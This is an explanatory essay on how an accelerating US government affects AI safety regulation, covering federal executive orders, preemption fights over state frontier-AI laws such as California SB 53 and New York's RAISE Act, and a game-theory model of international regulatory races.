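# How governments that want to speed up AI affect safety regulation, and whether regulators should fear over-regulating

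## What an accelerating government and precautionary regulation are

AI safety regulation consists of rules meant to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm. Many governments want such rules but also want the growth and military strength they expect from AI, and they weigh these goals differently. Since January 2025, the United States has prioritized speed. President Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety on his first day back in office. Three days later, he issued an order making it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025).

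One worry is that a government that wants AI sooner makes safety rules less likely, and that regulators who already fear regulating too much may then do too little. Whether safety rules become less likely is a question about politics that evidence can help settle. Whether regulators then do "too little" also depends on which rules are worth having. Over-regulation means having rules whose burdens, including lost or delayed benefits, outweigh the harm they prevent. Under-regulation means lacking rules that would have prevented enough harm to outweigh their burdens, so a regulator who decides against a bad rule is not under-regulating.

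An accelerating government is one that declares faster AI development as its aim and treats regulation mainly as an obstacle to it. Its attitude to regulation is the main thing that sets it apart, because almost every government wants a thriving AI industry. President Joe Biden, for example, included American leadership in AI among the guiding principles of Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). But he listed safety first and presented safeguards as a condition of getting AI's benefits.

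### Rules that apply before the harm

Precautionary regulation requires safeguards against a serious possible harm before it happens and before anyone has proved it likely. For example, if a company is training a model that might help an amateur make a biological weapon, a precautionary rule could require the company to test for that ability before release and report the results to the government.

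Under a pure liability system the company would have no such duty. If the model contributed to an attack, the victims could sue, and the prospect of a lawsuit would give the company a reason to take care. The strength of that reason depends on whether victims could prove the causal link and whether the company could pay the damages, both of which become less likely as the harm gets larger.

Lawmakers can also write rules for particular uses of AI, such as hiring, medical diagnosis or sexually explicit deepfakes. These rules usually address a known harm in a known setting and do not regulate the underlying model's general abilities. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that nearly all existing AI law is piecemeal in this way, covering privacy, consumer safety or cybersecurity but not the possibility of human extinction. Rules for particular uses can also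 be precautionary, as when a regulator must approve medical software before it is sold. But the dispute over frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, is mostly about requiring safeguards in advance.

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst and long-standing critic of precaution, argues in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022) that new technology should be legal by default, with lawsuits, product recalls and consumer law dealing with harm afterwards. His main reason is that people learn what goes wrong by trying things, so a rule that forbids the trial also prevents the learning. He adds that rules written in advance miss harms nobody foresaw. Yet he accepts strict precaution where harm would be catastrophic or irreversible, and gives autonomous weapons as an example. This is a large concession, because most proposals for frontier developers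 are about catastrophic harm. He would reply that a regulator must first show the danger with proper risk analysis, and that most AI products are nothing like a weapon.

### Weak and strong precaution

Precautionary regulation is based on the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental law and has no single agreed wording. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, quotes two very different versions.

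The weak version of the precautionary principle appears in the Rio Declaration of 1992. Where serious or irreversible damage threatens, governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This removes one excuse for delay, but it does not specify which measure a government should adopt, and opponents can still argue that a given rule costs too much to be "cost-effective". A duty to act requires a further premise, which Druzin and colleagues base on the size of the possible harm. They argue that because AI might threaten human survival, the right to life in international law obliges states to regulate it even though nobody knows the probability of that harm.

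The strong version comes from a statement that participants at a 1998 conference at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, drew up. It makes whoever proposes a risky activity "bear the burden of proof". For AI, this would mean that a developer must show a model to be safe before proceeding. Nobody can yet do that rigorously. The Trump administration's own *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes the inner workings of frontier systems as "poorly understood". Read literally, the strong version would amount to a ban until the science improves.

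A duty to publish a safety plan lies near the weak end. The company must state which dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them, but it can then release its model without official approval. A duty to obtain a licence lies near the strong end, because the company can't release its model until the regulator agrees. But if the regulator has to grant the licence unless it can identify a specific danger, most of the burden of proof moves back to the government. Duties to report test results or submit to an outside audit fall somewhere in between.

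Critics of precaution usually have the strong version in mind. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose objections Ethics Unwrapped summarises, calls the principle vague and incoherent. A rule that delays AI also delays any help AI would have given vaccine research, so precaution seems to forbid both the technology and its regulation. This objection is serious for anyone who would put the whole burden of proof on the developer. It is weaker against the Rio wording, which already requires a measure to be worth its cost. An argument against licences may therefore not apply to a duty to publish a safety plan.

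### Ways to accelerate, and who is listening

A government that wants to speed up AI can do four things. It can repeal existing rules. It can decline to make new ones, which may matter most for a young technology with few rules of its own, although this leaves no document for anyone to challenge. It can block other authorities' rules, as Trump tried to do to American states with Executive Order 14365 in December 2025, after Congress had dropped a proposed moratorium on state AI rules that summer. And it can subsidise construction or remove obstacles to it, for instance by guaranteeing loans to data-centre builders or exempting their sites from environmental review.

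A government can promote the building of AI infrastructure without changing any AI safety rules. This affects safety indirectly, because if more computing power arrives sooner, lawmakers have less time before the next generation of models. Governments that are not accelerating do this too. Biden signed an order on AI infrastructure six days before he left office, and Trump revoked it the following July with an order of his own, according to the notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.

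Much of what an accelerating government does is signalling. A signal is a statement or non-binding act that changes what others expect a government to do without changing the law. A binding act changes someone's legal duties or powers. A presidential order binds federal agencies, but it reaches a private company only where a statute lets an agency impose the duty.

Different audiences look for different things in a government's signals. State legislators want to know whether the federal government will override a bill or punish the state for passing it. Foreign governments try to judge whether Washington will join common rules and whether it will retaliate against theirs. Companies look a few years ahead, because testing teams take time to build and a company that expects no rule has less reason to prepare for one. A signal can also prompt a response the government did not want, since a state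 legislator who concludes that Washington will never act has a reason to pass a state law.

### The American record, January to July 2025

In *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, Harris and Jaikaran (2024) counted over 50 federal entities and more than 100 actions in Order 14110. Only a small part of the order put duties on frontier developers. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a statute about industrial supply for national defence, to have the Secretary of Commerce require reports from companies developing a "dual-use foundation model". The term covered general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks or evading human control.

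Until the Secretary settled on a better threshold, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies had to report:

- their training plans and the security around them;
- who held the model's weights, the learned numbers that make a trained model work, and how the holder protected them;
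- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a system do harm or misbehave.

Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those as well.

The reporting section required companies to hand over the results of the tests, but it did not require them to run the tests, and it gave the government no power to refuse permission. This is weak precaution on the scale from Rio to Wingspread. Druzin and colleagues understate the order's scope when they describe it as confined to fraud, disinformation, cybersecurity and the labour market, because the results that companies had to hand over included any on biological weapons and self-replication. Most of the order influenced companies through less forceful means. The Stimson Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term* (2025) traces this influence to agency guidelines and to safety requirements in government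 contracts.

Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), a bulk repeal that opens with complaints about diversity programmes and border policy. (He later linked the revocation to Order 14179 in Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), but Order 14179 already describes 14110 as revoked.) The revocation changed the law by ending the instruction to the Secretary of Commerce to collect the reports. It did not change the Defense Production Act, so the legal route Biden had used remained available.

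Revoking Biden's order did not by itself undo what agencies had done under it, so Order 14179 of 23 January addressed those actions. Trump told his advisers to review all of them, and told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any that stood in the way of AI dominance. He gave the Office of Management and Budget, which supervises the agencies, 60 days to revise two memoranda, and asked for an action plan within 180 days. The order bound federal officials, but it repealed no statute and created no new right that a company could enforce in court. For a frontier developer, its immediate effect was to indicate what to expect from the government.

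The same is true of Vice President JD Vance's speech at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February, which had no legal force. According to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He promised an action plan that would avoid "an overly precautionary regulatory regime", and invited other countries to follow the American model "if it makes sense for your nations". He also warned that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, which some were reportedly considering. Fox News reported that the United States and Britain did not sign a summit declaration on safe and trustworthy AI that 60 other countries signed.

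The speech quickly drew praise. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* applauded its "full-throated rejection" of regulation based on the precautionary principle. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, welcomed a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue. Both are sympathetic, so their praise is evidence of what the audience understood, but not of what it did afterward.

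The AI Action Plan followed on 23 July. In it, the White House recommended that agencies look for rules to repeal and consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding discretionary funding. It also recommended that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, revisit Biden-era investigations that might burden AI innovation. The plan "is not a formally binding document" (Rubin, Damle and colleagues, 2025, *President Trump's AI Action Plan*), so each recommendation changes the law only when an agency carries it out.

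Branch, Beller and Slocum (2025) object in *The Trump AI Action Plan is Deregulation Framed as Innovation* that the plan threatens the funding of states with "burdensome" AI rules but never defines the word. They write for Public Citizen, a consumer group hostile to the plan, but their point is a good one. Legislators who cannot tell which bills would lose the state funding may drop some that no agency would have penalized the state for passing. The plan also promises not to interfere with "prudent" state laws, but that word is just as vague.

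Trump signed three binding orders on the same day. One, as Branch and colleagues describe it, speeds up permits for data centres and authorises loan guarantees and other financial support. Another tells agencies to buy only AI models that meet tests of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A third promotes exports of American AI technology. None of them covered state AI laws, on which the administration had so far only signalled its position.

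### The administration's reasons

The plan's first reason for speeding up AI is competition. The White House describes a race for global dominance in which whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. It names China as the rival and notes that China has expanded its electricity grid quickly while American capacity has stagnated since the 1970s. The second reason is growth. The White House expects AI to bring new drugs, materials and manufacturing methods on the scale of an industrial revolution, and Vance told the Paris summit that this revolution would never come if over-regulation deterred innovators from taking risks.

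The plan also objects to what might have followed Order 14110, saying that the order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". This objection had some basis, because Biden had told agencies to take steps towards making safety guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure and had asked for recommendations on regulating models that might help in making weapons.

Vance's speech shows the distrust of speculative harms most plainly. He called the usual response to a new technology "too risk averse" and dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". He also suspected the motives of large companies that ask for safety rules, since such rules may protect them from smaller rivals. That can happen, but the reporting duty that Trump had just revoked is a poor example, because its threshold of 10²⁶ operations exempted the graduate students and nearly all of the start-ups that Vance said he wanted to protect.

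The Action Plan is less dismissive of AI's risks than the speech. It accepts that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", and calls for government scientists to work with developers to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks and weapons. It goes further on biology, where it would require every institution with federal research funding to order synthetic DNA and similar material only from suppliers who screen sequences and verify customers. This requirement would be enforced, not left to voluntary attestation. That is precautionary regulation by any ordinary definition, though the duty would fall on laboratories and their suppliers and not on the companies that train AI models.

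## How Washington's stance affects state safety laws

Congress has passed no law that sets safety duties for frontier developers, so the binding American rules come from the states. An administration that wants fewer rules can try to override state laws (preemption), or it can discourage state legislators from passing them.

Only Congress can reliably override state law. A valid federal statute overrides any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also write a clause naming the kinds of state law it wants to override. Courts then decide which laws the clause covers, and the Congressional Research Service explains that the Supreme Court relies mainly on Congress's purpose. Since 2016, the Court has interpreted these clauses without presuming that Congress meant to leave state law alone. A loosely drafted clause could therefore override more state laws than Congress intended. Just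 Security, a law and policy journal, raises this concern about proposals to exempt "generally applicable" state laws, because courts would have to decide for themselves when a law singles out AI.

The president cannot preempt state law on his own, but he can have the Justice Department sue a state, attach conditions to federal grants, have agencies publish their interpretations of existing statutes, or pressure state legislators. The Trump administration has used or threatened all of these since December 2025.

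### One national standard or fifty state ones

Technology companies want Congress to set a single national standard. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), made their case at a debate on 1 December 2026. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that he pointed to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal data they could use to do it. States may also define an AI product differently, leaving a company unsure which rules apply. He argued that small businesses find this hardest and that some may stop serving states where compliance is too difficult. CCIA's own economist estimates that preemption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035.

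The conflict over age checks is a real problem because a company can't satisfy two contradictory rules by following the stricter one. State laws on frontier developers rarely conflict in this way. They mostly require a company to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents, and a company that meets the shortest reporting deadline also meets the longer ones. The argument about small businesses hardly applies to these laws either, because the main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

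State lawmakers reply that the patchwork of state laws is smaller than the number of bills suggests. Trump has cited 1,200 state AI bills, but most bills never become law. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative research group, reports that states enacted only 136 of the 1,136 bills introduced in 2025, and that 26 of the new laws directly regulated AI companies. CCIA counted 1,134 bills introduced and 131 enacted that year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

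They also argue that Congress has not acted, and that states can try out rules for it to copy. There is some evidence for this. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, notes that the main federal safety proposal appears to borrow from the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. A national standard could also be strong. At the December debate, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, suggested that Congress match the strongest state protections. That would give companies much of the consistency they ask for, but with stricter regulation than most of them want.

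### The moratorium that failed

The first attempts at preemption did not include a national standard to replace state rules. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI rules, known as the moratorium, into Trump's budget bill. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, defended it as a way to spare federal agencies from navigating 50 state approaches when they bought AI. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had led a House task force on AI with him, objected that it "preempts with nothing", according to IT Brew's *How House Republicans are trying to modernize the Commerce Department* (2025).

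Senate Republicans tried to save the provision by narrowing it. The final drafts included an exemption for child online safety and put a state's existing broadband funds at risk only if it accepted a share of $500 million in extra broadband money. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) calls this a clear rejection of federal efforts to stop state regulation. But the margin overstates how many senators oppose preemption in general. It partly reflects the collapse of a deal, since Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass the provision, also voted to remove it.

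Republican leaders tried again in November. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, proposed adding a ban to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, and Trump urged Republicans to do it, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). That failed as well. On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365.

### What Order 14365 could do

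In the order, Trump told the Attorney General to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order did not itself cancel any state law. He gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and to make states with laws on that list ineligible for part of their federal broadband money. He told other agencies to consider similar conditions on their own grants, including a binding promise from a state not to enforce its AI law while the grant lasted. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to look for grounds on which existing federal law might override state rules.

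Shortly after the signing, Bullock (2025) reviewed these instructions in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* and found most of them legally weak.

**Lawsuits.** The administration's most discussed theory is that state AI laws burden trade between states. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts infer from this that a state may not interfere with it too much even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a state law generally survives unless it deliberately favours the state's own businesses. Under an older test, from 1970, a law fails if its burden on trade is "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefit. The Court used that test to strike down a rule that made Arizona cantaloupe growers pack their fruit in Arizona, and noted that the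 rule was not a safety law. A frontier safety law is meant to protect safety and treats developers inside and outside the state alike, so Bullock expects the leading examples to survive either test.

The task force could also argue that a state law conflicts with existing federal regulations, but few of these cover frontier AI. A government that tries to speed up AI by repealing federal rules, or by declining to write them, also gives up rules it could have used to challenge state laws.

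Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the task force on 9 January 2026. In October her successor, Todd Blanche, folded it into a new Super Intelligence Task Force. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* describes the new body's targets as foreign governments, criminal organisations and fraudsters who misuse AI. The new body took over the old group's staff and open cases, so suits against states can continue, though they are now one of its many tasks.

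**Grant conditions.** The grant money comes from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme (BEAD), which Congress created in 2021 with $42.45 billion to bring fast internet to places without it. About $21 billion remains after states planned their networks. The order threatens the "non-deployment" part, which states want to spend on uses such as training and telehealth.

It is unclear whether this is legal. Congress set a formula for sharing out BEAD money and did not tell officials to withhold it over AI policy. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island ruled against the Department of Transportation in a comparable case, where the department had made grants conditional on help with immigration enforcement. However, the BEAD statute makes officials' decisions unusually hard to challenge. Suits under the statute succeed only by showing corruption, fraud or misconduct, although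 a state might get around this by arguing that the officials had no authority to act at all. Bullock thinks the states would have a decent chance, but that the prospect of waiting years for the money could deter some legislatures even if they would win in the end.

The administration has been slow to carry out this threat. The Commerce Department missed the March deadline for its list, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, found in June that it still had not published one. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reports that on 30 September six senators, including two Republicans, were still asking for guidance on how states could use the money. New Hampshire alone was waiting to use nearly $200 million. Like the undefined word "burdensome" in the Action Plan, the missing list may deter more state bills than a published one would,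 but each missed deadline also makes the threat easier to ignore.

A broadband dispute shows that the administration is willing to use grants in this way. In October 2026, it offered California a $1.42 billion grant on terms that would stop the state from enforcing its internet regulations for 14 years, according to *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026).

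The FCC has the weakest case for preempting state AI laws. Congress gave it authority over telecommunications services, and an AI model is not one. Bullock quotes Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of preemption, who called the idea of using the FCC "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

The FTC went further on 1 July 2026, when its commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceiving consumers. The commissioners argue that users expect an AI system to aim for accurate answers, so a company that secretly steers answers towards an ideological goal may be deceiving them. They also argue that federal law overrides a state law that requires a company to do this, and they give Colorado's AI Act as an example. The FTC (2026) announcement describes such a law as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory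 scheme".

This theory has several gaps. A policy statement cannot override a state law unless a court accepts the reasoning behind it, and Bullock found no case of the FTC using Section 5 to displace a state civil rights or consumer law. The commissioners accept that a company can avoid liability by telling users what its model aims to do, so it could often obey both the state and the FTC. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) offers the commission's best reply, that a federal law can override a state law that obstructs its purpose, even where a company could obey both. On that view, Colorado pushes companies towards changes that would be hard to disclose fully.

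Even if a court accepted all of this, it would have little effect on frontier safety laws, because a duty to publish a safety plan or report an incident does not change a model's answers. The administration would need a different argument against those laws. It may argue that they violate freedom of speech, since the order directs the Commerce Department to identify disclosure duties that might do so.

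### Congress tries to write a standard

The administration returned to Congress on 20 March 2026 with a legislative framework. It proposed that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" and should not penalise a developer when someone else breaks the law with its product (Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*). States would keep their general laws on fraud and child protection, their control over where data centres go and their rules for their own use of AI. The White House also opposed a new federal regulator for AI, preferring existing agencies and industry-led standards (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). Lieu's complaint about the moratorium still largely applied, because states would have given up their frontier laws without a federal regulator to take over the work.

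Obernolte, who had spent months looking for a Democratic partner, offered more in return. He found one in Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. LawAI, the legal institute where Bullock works, reports that Trahan was moved to support a bill by the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability. On 4 June they released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years it would have barred states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to:

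- publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or over $1 billion in property damage;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger;
- undergo an audit twice a year by a licensed private body.

The draft bill described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) includes penalties of up to $1 million a day. Business groups including the Business Software Alliance supported the draft. Safety groups liked many of the duties it would impose but objected to its preemption of state laws. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the existing floor of state law into a federal ceiling. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states similarly warned that companies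 would use the preemption clause in court against other state laws.

The sponsors split the draft into separate bills and introduced the safety part on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. It covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. This is narrower than a ban on regulating development, but harsher in its timing. Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out that the preemption would begin at once and had no end date, while the market of private auditors meant to replace state oversight would take years to build.

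The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to a summary by BillTrack50. That is a stronger precaution than Biden's reporting duty, and the bill's lead sponsor was a Republican. Members of Congress who want preemption have had to offer more and more safety regulation to get it.

After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan changed the terms again, releasing an outline on 19 November that replaces the clause with floor preemption. The federal duties would displace weaker state laws but leave more protective ones standing, so companies would still face different rules in different states. Obernolte had not agreed to the change by the end of the month, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The outline leaves open who would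 decide whether a state law is "more protective". The comparison is easy when one law sets a 72-hour deadline and another sets 15 days, but harder when one requires audits and another gives whistleblowers a right to sue.

### Utah: a letter from the White House

Utah is the clearest known case of Washington directly pressuring a legislature over a frontier safety bill. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who had worked in sales at Google, proposed HB 286 for the 2026 session. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill would have applied to developers that train models above 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. They would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. Those with popular chatbots that children might use would also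 have needed a child protection plan, and whistleblowers could have sued.

A Utah House committee approved HB 286 without dissent. On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the Utah Senate's Republican majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and viewed it as "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate. Fiefia later said he had withdrawn it, as sponsors often do when they see that a bill won't pass.

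The letter probably contributed to the bill's failure. The bill had met no opposition in committee, the White House sent its objection to a leader of its own party with influence over the Senate's business, and calling a bill unfixable discourages anyone from trying to save it with amendments. But the senators have not publicly explained why they let it drop. Unanimous support in committee didn't guarantee a majority in the full Senate, and many bills fail in Utah's short session without any federal opposition. Even if the letter was decisive, it's unclear whether senators acted out of loyalty to Trump or worry about federal money.

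On 23 June Fiefia challenged a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in the Republican primary and won by 69.5% to 30.5%. This is decent evidence that a Republican can defy the White House on AI without losing Republican voters, though it doesn't show that they chose him because of AI, since many things affect a state Senate primary. The result may still change how other Republican legislators judge the risk of defying it. Fiefia plans to bring the bill back in 2027, so the letter may only have delayed it by a year.

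### Colorado: a law its governor already disliked

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required companies that build or use AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent unlawful discrimination and to keep extensive records of their efforts. It was the only state law Trump named in Order 14365. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

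The lawsuits may well have helped those who wanted a weaker law, since a state that expects to defend a statute in court has a reason to rewrite it first. But the timing doesn't prove that the lawsuits, or Washington, caused the change. Polis, a Democrat, had wanted to be rid of the law long before. Bullock notes that he had supported broad federal preemption for that purpose, although he had signed the law himself. The old version was also due to take effect on 30 June, so legislators who disliked it had to act that spring whatever Washington did. And one of the two lawsuits came from a private company, which could have sued under any president.

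Other states were already moving the same way. NYU CSMaP (2025), a research centre at New York University, found that during 2025 states had generally moved away from rules on algorithmic discrimination and reviews before release, and towards transparency and consumer protection. Most legislatures had finished their 2025 sessions months before Trump signed Order 14365, so the order could not have started the shift, though his earlier signals could have contributed to it.

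Federal pressure on Colorado continued after the state softened its law. In July the FTC used the revised law as its main example of a state law that might be preempted, because AI companies could still be liable for discrimination by their customers. Other states could reasonably conclude that softening their own laws would do little to protect them from federal pressure.

### The laws that passed anyway

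California's SB 53 became law in September 2025, after the Senate had removed the moratorium. A leaked draft of Order 14365 criticised SB 53 by name, but the published order did not. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order. Even supporters of regulation dispute the act's merits. In Illinois, SB 315 passed almost unanimously in 2026. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) quotes its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, dismissing Trump's threat: "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent". Connecticut's governor signed SB 5 after CCIA had asked him to veto it.

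The table gives their main terms. The New York reporting deadline and fines come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the Illinois dates from the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | Who it covers | Main duties and penalties | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers. Fines of up to $1 million per violation | Signed September 2025; in force since January 2026 |
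| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | Signed December 2025; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Adopt protocols against catastrophic harm; pay for a yearly independent audit of compliance | Signed July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
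| Connecticut SB 5 | A broad range of AI uses, including hiring | Tell job applicants about the use of AI | Signed 2026; hiring duty begins October 2027 |

SB 5 belongs with the laws on particular uses of AI. The other three are precautionary laws for frontier developers, and they got stricter over time, as New York shortened the reporting deadline and Illinois added outside audits. If Washington's stance had frightened these legislatures, the later laws would probably be weaker.

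States had enacted 109 AI laws in total by 1 July 2026, slightly fewer than the 121 enacted by the same date in 2025. The number of states that had enacted at least one fell more sharply, from 39 to 29. Pluribus News, which covers state legislatures, concluded that Trump's efforts had probably changed the types of bills that passed without doing much to limit their number. Legislators introduced more AI bills than the year before, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit whose members include technology companies.

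These totals are a poor measure of safety regulation. A law on deepfakes counts the same as one on catastrophic risk, and bills that legislators never introduced because they expected a fight with Washington are left out. The totals do show that the order did not stop state lawmaking. Some legislators have treated federal inaction as a reason to act, and Fiefia said at the December debate that states had stepped in because Congress had not.

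### Does the pressure work mainly on Republicans?

Federal pressure probably deters Republican states more than Democratic ones. A Republican legislator may need the president's goodwill and has little to gain from a public quarrel with him, while a Democrat in California or New York may gain votes from one. There is also a financial reason, which Bullock quotes from Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry's arguments during the fight over the moratorium. Small conservative states with large rural populations, they said, need broadband money that rich progressive states can afford to refuse.

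The frontier bills fit this expectation. Three passed in states with Democratic governors, and the one that failed after a White House letter was in Utah. But Democratic legislatures might have passed more of these laws under any president, so the relevant comparison is between Republican states before and after the pressure began. Texas and Utah had both passed general AI laws before Order 14365. Since then, Republican legislators have kept introducing AI bills, and both Republican- and Democratic-led states have restricted how chatbots interact with people, especially children. In Illinois, nearly all Republican legislators voted for SB 315.

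One explanation that fits these facts is that Republican states continue to regulate where the White House has said it does not object. It told reporters it would not target state laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. It does object to state frontier safety laws, but the evidence on those from Republican states comes largely from one bill in Utah. Colorado also complicates this explanation, because a Democratic governor signed the most prominent retreat from regulation.

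The fall from 39 states to 29 is not clear evidence of a wider effect, partly because Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota do not hold regular sessions in even-numbered years. That accounts for at most four of the ten states, though shorter sessions elsewhere may account for more. A better test of whether Republican states are holding back will come in 2027, when all four legislatures return and Fiefia reintroduces his bill.

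## How one country's stance affects rules in other countries

President Trump can't preempt other countries' laws or withhold their broadband funding, but he can influence their governments by changing what they expect the United States to do or by threatening to punish them for regulating American companies. Vance did both in his Paris speech.

The usual fear is a race to the bottom, in which each country loosens its rules because it expects others to, and all end up with weaker rules than they would prefer. Whether a speech can start such a race depends on how much a country gains by loosening its rules when others don't.

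### A two-country game

Suppose two countries each decide whether to regulate AI or loosen their rules, without knowing what the other will do. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both regulate and 2 if both loosen, so both would prefer common rules to none. A country that regulates alone gets 1, because it bears the burden of its own rules and still faces danger from the other country's models. The table shows one country's payoffs, with two possible values for loosening while the other country regulates.

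| | The other country regulates | The other country loosens |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulate** | 3 | 1 |
| **Loosen** | 4 or 2.5 | 2 |

If a country's payoff from loosening alone is 4, the business its companies take from the regulated rival outweighs any extra danger. Each country then loosens whatever it expects the other to do, because loosening gets it 4 instead of 3 if the other regulates, and 2 instead of 1 if the other loosens. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Signals don't change the outcome, because a country that is sure its rival will regulate still prefers to loosen. The countries would need something that changes the payoffs, such as a treaty with penalties.

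Loosening alone might pay only 2.5 if the danger is shared. An engineered virus that escapes from the loosening country, for example, would harm that country too. A country that expects the other to regulate now does better by regulating (3 against 2.5), while one that expects the other to loosen does better by loosening (2 against 1). Its choice depends on the probability, *p*, that the other will regulate:

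- Regulating gives an expected payoff of 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*.
- Loosening gives 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 0.5*p*.

Regulating is at least as good as loosening when 1 + 2*p* ≥ 2 + 0.5*p*. This simplifies to 1.5*p* ≥ 1, so *p* must be at least two-thirds. The prisoner's dilemma has no such threshold, because loosening gives 2 + 2*p*, which is greater than 1 + 2*p* at every probability.

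Signals therefore change another country's choice only in the shared-danger game, and only when they move *p* across two-thirds. A speech that lowers *p* from 90% to 70% doesn't change the listener's choice, but one that lowers it from 80% to 50% makes the listener loosen its rules. Two countries that would both rather regulate can end up loosening their rules because each wrongly expects the other to do so.

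A government's announcement that it will loosen AI safety rules may also be easier to believe than a promise to adopt them. Each country gains when the other regulates, so a government that secretly plans to loosen its rules has a reason to promise regulation anyway. Governments have less reason to announce loosening, unless they are speaking mainly to voters or companies at home.

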